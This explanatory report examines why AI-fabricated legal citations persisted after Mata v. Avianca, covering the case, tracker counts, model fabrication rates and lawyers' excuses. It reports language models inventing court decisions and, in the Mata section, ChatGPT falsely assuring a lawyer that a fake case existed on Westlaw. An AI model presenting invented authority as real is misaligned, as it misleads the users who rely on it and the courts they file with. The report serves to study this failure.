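# Why widely publicized AI failures often fail to change professional practice

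## What happened in Mata v. Avianca, and why was it expected to change how lawyers work?

*Mata v. Avianca* is a personal-injury case in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. On June 22, 2023, federal judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The story was reported worldwide and became the standard warning about hallucination, the term for false content that a language model presents as fact. Such filings continued. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, more than half of them from 2026. Part of the reason they continued lies in what went wrong in *Mata*, which was more complicated than the headlines suggested.

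### How a lawyer cites a case

American courts decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions. A lawyer who wants a judge to accept a legal point therefore names earlier cases in which a court accepted it, and gives each one a citation. This one, with the airline's name slightly shortened, comes from the Mata brief:

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

The citation first names the parties. It then points to volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, starting at page 1339. The parentheses contain the court (the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit) and the year. Lawyers often add a second page number, called a pincite, for the exact page with the quotation or point they rely on.

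Anyone can check a legal citation, because it gives the exact place where a decision is published. A lawyer types it into Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two big subscription databases, or into a free one such as CourtListener, and the decision comes up. The citation given for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, leads to a page inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. *Varghese* is a fabricated citation, a reference to an authority that does not exist. Confirming that a case does not exist takes longer than finding a real one, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?*. When the filer skips the check, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it.

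Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires a lawyer to sign each paper filed with the court. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. People who represent themselves certify the same thing. Since 1993 the duty has also continued after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending an argument after learning it has no merit can violate the rule. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means.

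### The brief, and the defense of the brief

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court, where Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practice. His colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record, but Schwartz kept doing the legal work. In January 2023 Avianca asked Judge Castel to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Schwartz needed cases holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that limit.

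*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what Schwartz did next. His firm worked mainly in New York state courts. It had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account and used a research service called Fastcase, where its access to federal cases was limited. Schwartz found nothing on Fastcase and turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. The response discussed the law in general terms and named no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings", and for more cases. ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts, but he never had the full text of any of the cases. He confirmed two of them on Fastcase, so he had a working way to check. He also looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, though his testimony doesn't establish whether he looked before the brief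 was filed or some weeks after.

LoDuca signed the brief on March 1. He had read it for style, and had opened none of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers tried to look up the cited cases. Two weeks later they told the court that they could not locate most of them, and that the few they had located did not support the points claimed. They listed seven by name. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz did read it, but neither man withdrew the brief. Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere he couldn't access, perhaps because they were unpublished.

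Castel also searched for the cases without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching purported copies of eight of the nine decisions, some only in excerpt. A month later, the software developer Simon Willison read the public docket and noticed that five of the attachments were screenshots of ChatGPT with a button from its interface still visible. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, Willison (2023) could believe that the first citations were an innocent mistake, but he found the second filing harder to excuse because, when he tried to make ChatGPT expand *Varghese* into a full description, it often produced obvious warnings instead.

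Reading the attached *Varghese* opinion would have exposed it as fake. It begins as a wrongful-death claim over one man, then becomes another man's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. It cites other decisions that do not exist and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

On May 4 Castel issued an order to show cause, a court's demand that someone explain why they should not be sanctioned. Three weeks later Schwartz admitted in an affidavit that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he had asked the chatbot whether *Varghese* was real and received a reply that it was, and that it could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He said this reassurance had misled him. In a second affidavit, on June 6, he said he had asked only after Castel's May order, when he already suspected the answer, and that the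 reply had confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Whichever version is true, asking ChatGPT could not verify the case. Willison explains that a chatbot produces the most likely continuation of a conversation, and the most likely reply to "are you sure?" is yes.

Castel listed six opinions invented by ChatGPT that the lawyers acknowledged did not exist: *Varghese*, *Miller*, *Petersen*, *Shaboon*, *Martinez* and *Durden*. A seventh, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shares its name with a real 1996 Supreme Court decision, but the brief gave the wrong court, year, series of reports and page, and Castel described it as a case that "does not exist as cited". Later accounts that say seven presumably include *Zicherman*. One is in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, by Elrod (2026), chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Fifth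 Circuit. The number matters less than Castel's observation, in a footnote that news coverage mostly passed over, that only one of the real authorities in the brief fully supported the point it was cited for, and one more did so in part.

Castel could sanction the lawyers only if he found bad faith, not just carelessness, because he had raised the issue himself without a motion from Avianca. He found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had signed the filing without making any inquiry, had sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had concealed that he could not find *Varghese*, and had told the court that ChatGPT "supplemented" his research when it was almost all of it. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April. Besides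 imposing the $5,000 penalty, he made them write to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The firm disputed the finding in a statement to The New York Times, reported in *ChatGPT Lawyers Are Ordered to Consider Seeking Forgiveness* (2023), saying that its people had erred in good faith by not believing that "a piece of technology could be making up cases".

### Why a language model invents a citation

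Invented cases are a predictable result of how developers build language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination in two stages. In the first, developers train a model on a huge body of text. The model can learn things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but it cannot infer arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns. The paper derives a minimum hallucination rate for such facts after this stage, equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage is meant to correct such errors, but most of the tests that developers optimize for give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess always scores at least as well as a blank.

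Case citations seem especially prone to the same problem. Their form is rigid and extremely common, so a model reproduces it perfectly, but the volume and page numbers assigned to an obscure case are arbitrary. Schwartz was also asking for support for a proposition that Castel later rejected, so there may have been few real cases to supply. Demir tested a related situation in 2026 by giving models a passage from a court opinion and a list of possible holdings that sometimes omitted the right one. When it was missing, six text-generating models picked a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time, even though they could choose "none of these". These were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may well do better.

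Better models fabricate far fewer citations than those of 2023, but they are still not close to safe for unchecked use. Many people had expected them to eliminate the problem. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive default versions of free ChatGPT. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with twenty citations would contain at least one fabrication about three times in four at the GPT-5.1 rate, and more than one time in five at the best rate. Even models with web search still invent scholarly references, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

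### The publicity, and what people expected of it

Close to 70 people packed the courtroom for the hearing on June 8, 2023, according to *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) in The New York Times. The Associated Press distributed *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them* (Neumeister, 2023), which led with the lawyers' claim that ChatGPT had fooled them. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, also covered the story. By June 2026, other courts had cited the case 289 times, according to LexisNexis figures reported in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

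At the hearing, the lawyers' counsel argued that the two had already "suffered enough" from this exposure, according to an account by the law firm Seyfarth. Castel fined them $5,000 anyway, though he weighed the publicity in judging them unlikely to repeat their conduct. A Rule 11 sanction is also meant to deter "comparable conduct by others similarly situated", and Castel set the amount with that general deterrence in mind.

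Observers thought the news coverage would do much to change how lawyers work. Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, told Weiser and Schweber that the affair had "an unintended silver lining in the form of deterrence". Rebecca Roiphe of New York Law School said that it had made the question of chatbots in legal practice urgent. The legal commentator David Lat was more cautious. In *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*, Lat (2023) warned readers at large firms not to assume that only small-time injury lawyers would do this, and passed on a report that a partner at a large firm had already received memos with fake citations from at least two junior lawyers.

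Willison gave the clearest account of why the story might change lawyers' behavior. Every page of ChatGPT carried a notice that it might produce inaccurate information, but he assumed users ignored it. People do respond to stories, he wrote, and this one would spread and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals against making similar mistakes". Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) quoted that sentence and said he had "naively assumed" it. He had just seen a database of 116 such cases, 20 of them from that month. The database can't settle whether his 2023 prediction was wrong, because it lists failures and doesn't count the lawyers who started checking ChatGPT's output.

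Much of this optimism rested on Schwartz's explanation at the hearing that he "did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases". If ignorance was the cause, news coverage could reasonably be expected to prevent similar mistakes. Castel's findings only partly fit that explanation. LoDuca's failure had nothing to do with chatbots, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years and would have signed a brief with invented cases wherever they came from. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and told nobody.

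### What a changed practice would consist of

Verification would have prevented the *Mata* filing. Here, verification means that before a paper goes to the court, a person opens every authority it cites and reads enough to confirm that the case exists and says what the paper claims. Having heard of *Mata*, attending a training session, adopting an AI policy or asking the chatbot does not meet this standard.

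Checking a citation requires reading the decision as well as looking it up. Liu and colleagues sort bad legal citations into five kinds. Looking up the citation is enough to catch two of them, a case that does not exist and a name that does not match its citation. Catching the other three (a wrong page, an altered quotation, a real decision that does not support the point) requires reading the text. Elrod noted in 2026 that the problem now often takes these subtler forms. The brief before her contained 16 fabricated quotations, nearly all attributed to real decisions, so a lawyer who only confirmed that the cases existed would have found little wrong.

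Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations before 2023. Castel's first finding against LoDuca was that he had not read "a single case" cited over his own signature. Even people who knew about the danger still needed to check. When the lawyers' own counsel answered the order to show cause, the first version of their brief listed three of the fake cases in its table of authorities, although counsel knew those cases were fake. They caught the mistake by looking at the document again, and corrected it themselves.

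## How many fabricated citations have courts found since 2023, and what can the count show?

By November 23, 2026, the fullest public list of court decisions about AI hallucinations had 2,334 entries. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains it. Willison's 116 cases in May 2025 and Demir's 2,203 in October 2026 both came from this list. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin began it in April 2025, when he was discussing the limits of language models in law and realized how little data existed on hallucinations.

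The list counts decisions, so it can't give the number of fabricated citations. *Mata*, for example, is a single entry, in which Charlotin records ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Castel named six fabricated opinions, so the tally within an entry also depends on who is counting and how.

### What gets onto the list

A decision qualifies if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opposing party's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions where a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to track every fake citation, and some have nothing to do with AI. Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 order from a federal court in Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation.

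Some entries fit the definition only loosely. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court never established whether the brief contained a hallucination, and Charlotin's notes rely on his own citation-checking software, which found at least two. In a California case from the same month, a lawyer had taken a nonexistent case from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The judge called it an inadvertent error and refused to impose sanctions. One of the earliest entries concerns a Brazilian lawyer fined for a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT, which isn't really a citation problem.

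Many entries on the list involve no lawyer and no punishment, though news reports often treat it as a record of punished lawyers. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* described the 129 cases then on the list that way in 2025. Of the 50 most recent decisions on the list in late January 2026, 20 had led only to a warning. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the whole list on October 12, 2026, and found 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The other 20 or so involved people such as expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Only 116 of the lawyer entries were flagged for a professional sanction.

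About two-thirds of all entries are American, partly because American court records are easier to search. Other counts are of similar size. In June 2026, when Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, UNC Law Library found 889 decisions on LexisNexis with a warning about suspect citations and 797 on Westlaw. Comparing the three lists case by case would give a rough idea of how many decisions all of them miss. For Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reports 100 entries, including suspected and disputed cases, up from the two or three he knew of in February 2025.

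### The running total and the flow

Headlines usually give the running total, which would keep setting records even if courts found only one new case a month. The rate of new cases is more informative, and the published totals give a first estimate of it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the figure for the end of 2025.

| Date | Running total | Reported by | Added per day since the previous date |
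|---|---|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 | Willison | |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government | 2.7 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | Robert | 3.4 |

The list grew about twice as fast in early 2026 as it had in 2025, held that pace until October, and then slowed. If Robert's total was already a week old when the article came out, the last figure is closer to four. These rates depend on how much time Charlotin had and on when he added each decision, which can be months after a judge issued it. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Government that maintaining the list was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

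Sorting the decisions by ruling date avoids part of that problem. In May 2026, Charlotin said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that growth had looked exponential the previous fall but had since leveled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. In November, his figures for 2026 were 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. The first three quarters average 424, slightly above that range, and seem to show a steady decline.

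Most of that decline may come from late additions. Charlotin keeps finding older decisions, so the count for a recent quarter always starts too low. On December 29, 2025, the whole list had 712 entries. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the November total leaves 944 decisions from 2025 and earlier, so later searching raised the count for those years by about a third.

A fairer comparison counts each quarter the same length of time after it ended. Charlotin gave his estimate of 350 to 400 in May, about seven weeks after the first quarter ended. In November, about seven weeks after the third quarter ended, the count for that quarter was 376, near the middle of his range. His estimate was loose, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the rate was about level from January to September.

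The drop since October looks more real, though the period is short and the quarter isn't over. In the first 54 days of the fourth quarter, Charlotin recorded 117 decisions, or 2.2 a day. A copy of his list from late January 2026 already included 48 decisions dated January 10 to 23, or 3.4 a day, although he'd had only days to find them. Late additions will raise the autumn figure, but the January figure was also counted before late additions.

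### Does the growth mean that nobody learned?

In July, Langham (2026) wrote for the Maryland State Bar Association that Charlotin's data showed 1,238 more American cases since the *Mata* decision. Langham concluded that people who thought *Mata* had got the profession's attention were "wrong on all counts".

Vaquill found 361 American entries involving lawyers from 2026 alone, about three years after *Mata*. The publicity did not stop those lawyers, but a count of failures is not enough to show that the profession as a whole failed to learn.

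One objection is that the total is weak evidence of what lawyers learned, because most of the people on the list aren't lawyers. Self-represented litigants make up 59% of Charlotin's American entries and 64% of Lee's British ones. They had less reason to follow a story about professional discipline, and many have no subscription to a legal database.

But this objection makes the problem smaller without changing the trend. American entries involving lawyers went from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. Langham's totals for all American entries were 11, 37 and 524, plus roughly 920 for 2026 so far, so lawyers account for between 36% and 40% of entries in every year. (These shares are approximate because the totals for the first three years date from July and the lawyer counts from October, and the first two years have very few entries.) Cases involving lawyers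 grew about as fast as the rest in Charlotin's American entries, which doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' claim that the self-represented share has risen every year.

The count also lags behind changes in practice, because courts often rule months after a brief is filed. The gap was 16 weeks in *Mata*, and other courts have taken much longer. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants reported fabricated quotations in January 2026. The other side's lawyers admitted the next day that they had used AI without checking the citations. The sanctions ruling Brinsa cites is dated November 13, ten months later. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware federal case in which the judge imposed sanctions for a brief from the year before. So a good part of the cases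 counted in early 2026 come from briefs written in 2025, and a lawyer who began checking citations last spring might not affect the count until this winter. The apparent drop since October likewise reflects filings from months earlier.

People are also looking harder for fabricated citations. Charlotin had to reconstruct 2023 and 2024 after the fact, so the low counts for those years may partly reflect how little anyone was searching at the time. He now combines tips with targeted searches and automated extraction. Opposing lawyers also have a new reason to check, because they have learned that a court may order the other side to pay for the hours they spend exposing a fake. These changes raise the count even if lawyers submit fake citations at the same rate.

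Detection may also be getting harder. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support, though the same filing may also contain invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes false claims and false quotations as difficult to discover. If AI mistakes are shifting toward these subtler forms, fewer will end up in a ruling, and the count could fall even if the briefs have not improved.

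### The missing denominator

The biggest gap in the count is the number of filings that people prepared with AI and that could have contained a fake citation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases, checks each one and deletes two that don't exist leaves no trace in any court record. If thousands of lawyers learned to do this from *Mata*, the list of fabricated citations would be shorter as a result, but we couldn't tell from the list because we don't know how long it would have been otherwise.

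*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented hallucination cases with the roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. The rate looks tiny because the 40 million includes many cases where an AI hallucination couldn't appear, either because nobody filed a brief that cites case law or because no AI was used for the briefs. Surveys of how many lawyers use AI wouldn't solve this, because a lawyer who says yes may use it only for emails, and such surveys leave out self-represented litigants.

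The count is the product of three numbers: how many filings people prepare with AI, the share of those that contain a hallucination, and the share of the faulty ones that a court catches and Charlotin finds. Only the product is known. For American lawyers, it rose nearly fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. In the table below, all the numbers are invented except those in the last column.

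| | AI-assisted filings by lawyers | Share with a hallucination | Share of those caught and listed | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 1% | 1.4% | 14 |
| 2025, if AI use grew fast | 800,000 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 207 |
| 2025, if AI use grew slowly | 300,000 | 3.3% | 2.1% | 207 |

In the second row, lawyers became considerably more careful, but the number of cases still rose almost fifteenfold because eight times as many filings involved AI and three times the share of faulty filings came to light. In the third row, the error rate of lawyers or their tools more than tripled. Allowing for rounding, both rows give 207 entries. The error rate fell if the number of AI-assisted filings, multiplied by the chance of an error being caught and listed, grew more than fifteenfold. At the pace up to early October, lawyer entries for 2026 would come to a little over twice the 2025 figure, so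 the error rate fell that year if the same product more than doubled. That seems quite possible, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

Charlotin doubts that the problem is large. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He sells a citation checker called PelAIkan and would benefit if the problem seemed larger, which makes his remark somewhat more credible, but he has no better denominator than anyone else.

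### How often an unchecked draft contains a fake

The only part of this that can be measured directly is how often the tools invent citations when no one checks them. The ChatGPT experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the fabrication rate fell from about 25% to 1.23% and then rose to 6.57%, comes close to the conditions behind the court cases. The researchers based their drafting requests on documents that courts had flagged for hallucinations. All eight models were free default versions, which self-represented litigants and many lawyers would probably have used.

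The rates are minimum figures because they exclude altered quotations and misdescribed rulings. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as hallucinated only if it matched no real case or if its name belonged to a different one.

The chances given earlier that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one fabrication come from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, where *p* is the probability that any one citation is fabricated. The result is more than 99% at GPT-3.5's rate, compared with 22% for the best GPT-4o release and 74% for GPT-5.1. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that errors are independent. Models probably do worse on obscure questions than on famous ones, so fabrications would cluster in certain briefs. At GPT-5.1's rate, a 20-citation brief would still contain 1.3 fabrications on average, but more clustering would mean that fewer briefs contain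 any.

The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but it compares the last model with the best of the eight, which makes the deterioration look as large as possible. The improvement since GPT-3.5 is still large, although newer models offset part of it by putting more citations in each document and choosing less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case named by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, while for GPT-4o the figure went as low as 105. A less famous case may fit the argument better, but readers are less likely to recognize it, and it is harder to look up.

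GPT-5.1 is also no longer current. Demir tested one of its successors, GPT-6 Luna, but the task was choosing a holding from a list, so the results can't be converted into a fabrication rate for drafted briefs. That gap matters because Charlotin attributes most of the 2026 decline to better models and tools. The Princeton results don't contradict him, since they stop in late 2025. If he is right, the number of cases could fall close to zero even if no lawyers started checking citations. The count would then be weak evidence of whether lawyers had learned, whether it rose or fell.

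Tools built for lawyers have had the same problem. In a preregistered evaluation published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading AI legal research products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, as both Demir and UNC Law Library report. Those products retrieve real documents before they answer, and companies had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. The figures aren't comparable to the Princeton ones, because they count faulty answers rather than faulty citations and describe products that companies have had time to improve. Only 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries identify the AI tool. Among those, Vaquill counted 30 to 40 that mention a product sold to lawyers and about 57 that mention ChatGPT or another GPT model.

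Given these error rates, the list seems surprisingly short. If lawyers filed 20-citation briefs from GPT-5.1 without checking them, and courts caught every fake, fewer than 500 briefs would account for all 361 American lawyer entries from 2026. Lawyers have almost certainly used AI on far more briefs than that. Either most of them check the output, most use it in ways that don't produce citations, or many fabricated citations in court files have gone unnoticed. The first would mean the warning largely worked. In its post, UNC Law Library leans toward the last, noting "somewhat chillingly" that the only visible cases are those where someone got caught and a court reported it.

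Researchers could estimate how common fabricated citations are by checking a random sample of court filings, including ones nobody complained about. In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would cost more per document, because the federal filing system charges by the page and free case-law databases have gaps. It would also have to record who wrote each filing, because a law firm's fabricated citation is better evidence of what the profession has learned than a self-represented tenant's.

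## Who files fabricated citations, and how do they explain it?

Most of the lawyers whom American courts have caught with AI-fabricated citations work alone or in small firms. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) downloaded Charlotin's American cases on October 9, 2025, and kept the ones involving lawyers or paralegals. After she dropped a duplicate and two cases that concerned self-represented litigants, 114 remained, with rulings from June 2023 to October 2025. She read the orders to see whose filing was at fault, then looked up the size of each firm, though she sometimes had to guess that a lawyer practiced alone. The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices because some briefs listed lawyers from more than one firm.

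| Lawyers in the firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 700 | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

So practices with at most 25 lawyers make up 90% of the total. Whether they are over-represented depends on what share of the lawyers who file court papers work in such practices. Pfefferkorn says only that the profession is "dominated by small and solo practices". Counting firms would mislead, because a solo lawyer and a thousand-lawyer firm each count as one. If 90% of lawyers who file court papers work in small practices, they are no more likely than other filers to appear in the sample. If the share is 75%, they are about three times as likely, and if it is 50%, nine times. The true share is probably well below 90%, since government offices and big firms handle a good deal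 of litigation. Some over-representation therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown.

Even a large excess of small-firm lawyers wouldn't show that they are more careless, because a big firm can have a second person check a brief and catch the fake before anyone outside sees it. Pfefferkorn's figures also predate most of the lawyer cases now on Charlotin's list, including several at very large firms. Her sample included no prosecutors and only two government offices. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that Rudy Renfer, then an assistant United States attorney, had knowingly submitted an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings.

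The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 64 of Pfefferkorn's cases (56%) and for the defendant in 35 (31%). The other 15, such as bankruptcy and probate matters, didn't fit either label. The imbalance between plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers may reflect the firm-size pattern, because people who sue as individuals often hire small practices.

Only 34 of the 114 cases named an AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Westlaw's AI products were second, with six. In Vaquill's count a year later, GPT models appeared in about half of the entries that named a tool, so the pattern seems stable. It is weak evidence of which tool is riskiest, since ChatGPT may be the one that most lawyers use. Courts also often learn the tool's name from the lawyer, and at least one lawyer blamed the wrong product.

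Pfefferkorn left out 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants, who already outnumbered the lawyers. She proposes that every court make lawyers declare that they understand AI can make mistakes, and that every state bar require a course on AI research tools. As she says, neither measure would help people without a lawyer. They don't take bar courses or read ethics opinions, and they have no license to lose. Warnings would have to come from the court's own forms and staff, or from the chatbot.

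### What the lawyers say

Two news outlets have collected lawyers' explanations. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologized. Its reporters also contacted sanctioned lawyers directly, but few replied. Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviews 23 cases. Both articles worked from Charlotin's list and include some of the same lawyers, so their samples aren't independent. Both report that the most common explanation is to blame somebody else, though neither gives a tally.

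The explanations fall into roughly five kinds, and many lawyers offer two or three at once.

**They didn't know.** More publicity should help most with lawyers who didn't know that AI invents cases. One lawyer told a U.S. District Court in Florida (2025) that he had never used AI for legal work before and was unfamiliar with the process. A California lawyer, fined $10,000 in September 2025, said he hadn't known that AI often fabricates sources. He had asked ChatGPT to "enhance" his briefs, used other AI tools to check the results for errors, and filed them without reading them. He evidently thought the text needed checking, but hadn't learned that using another AI tool is no substitute for opening the cited cases.

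Other lawyers knew about the danger but didn't connect it with the tool they were using. James Johnson, an Alabama lawyer, told a judge that he knew ChatGPT was unreliable but didn't expect the same of Ghostwriter Legal, a plug-in for Microsoft Word. The plug-in ran on ChatGPT by default, according to its product information. An Oklahoma lawyer didn't expect ChatGPT to add citations when he asked it only to make his writing more persuasive, and a California lawyer said he mistook Google's AI Overviews for ordinary search results. News coverage could have helped these lawyers if it had covered more than cases where lawyers asked chatbots to find precedents.

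**They trusted a legal brand.** In January 2026 a Pennsylvania lawyer received a $4,000 sanction for eight fake citations. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that they came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". A lawyer in Washington, DC, who had used Westlaw for twenty years before trying LexisNexis's AI product, told the court that he would previously have "highly recommended it". He admitted ignoring the vendor's warning to double-check citations. The *Mata* coverage may even have encouraged this kind of mistake, since a lawyer who concluded from it that ChatGPT was the problem could reasonably think that paying for a professional product was the careful response. Publicity about errors in those products would help such a lawyer more than another story about ChatGPT.

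**They ran out of time.** Johnson also said that he was at a hospital with a relative recovering from surgery when the court moved up a conference. He could have used Fastcase in a separate browser window, but he found it "tedious to toggle back and forth" on a laptop. Lawyers in Michigan blamed an internet failure shortly before a midnight deadline, when they had about 1,500 pages of exhibits to file. They said they had a standard verification process but had not carried it out properly. A New York lawyer who hadn't checked a clerk's draft explained that her husband had recently died.

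These people would probably have learned little from another news story, although a vivid one might have led them to give citation checks higher priority before a midnight deadline. Lack of time is a more believable excuse for missing a misdescribed holding than for missing a case that doesn't exist, because reading a case takes far longer than looking it up. One lawyer, arguing that she shouldn't have to pay for the time her opponent spent checking citations, said that typing one into Westlaw or LexisNexis takes 7.6 seconds. At that speed, looking up twenty citations takes about two and a half minutes.

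Some lawyers say that someone else wrote the filing. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired a freelance paralegal to draft the brief and didn't review the authorities in it. A Hawaii lawyer blamed a lawyer hired by the day, and an Arizona lawyer blamed an "experienced and credentialed" brief writer. In *Mata*, LoDuca likewise said he had signed the work of a colleague he trusted.

The arrangement is especially common when a lawyer from another state takes a federal case. The court usually lets the visitor appear if a lawyer admitted there joins the case as local counsel, and both may sign the briefs. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a fee dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides had this arrangement and both filed fabricated citations. The two visiting lawyers had drafted with AI and checked nothing. The two local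 lawyers hadn't reviewed the citations and said they didn't know their colleagues used AI. One of them, Mark McClinton, had let his colleague add McClinton's signature to earlier filings that McClinton hadn't read and didn't know were being filed. He didn't use AI, so his two-lawyer firm had no policy on it.

Having more lawyers sign a filing doesn't necessarily mean that more of them check it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers for one company had all violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority. In the Pennsylvania case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) records that the visiting firm engaged local counsel on October 21, 2025. He filed a motion for the client that the judge granted on October 30, which left him little time to get to know the case or a colleague's research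 habits.

Courts disagree about how much to blame the local lawyer. In the Mississippi case, Judge Sharion Aycock fined both lawyers $1,000 and removed them from the case. In a Delaware federal case, Law360 reports, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. The judge found all three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

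A lawyer who never uses ChatGPT can easily ignore stories about it. News that courts punish people for signing a colleague's draft without reading it might get that lawyer's attention. After his law clerk used AI without telling him, a Texas lawyer told the court that staff must now give him a printout of every case they cite, with the passage they rely on marked. If he reads the printouts, this would catch fabricated citations whether or not anyone admitted to using AI.

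**Some deny using AI.** In February 2026 the Nebraska lawyer Greg Lake told the state's supreme court that he hadn't used AI and had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were unconvinced and referred him for discipline, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*. Publicity can do little about such denials except teach lawyers that they tend to backfire. Judges have repeatedly said that prompt admission reduces the penalty, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Fletcher*. But publicity could also encourage denial if stories of humiliated lawyers make others more afraid to admit anything.

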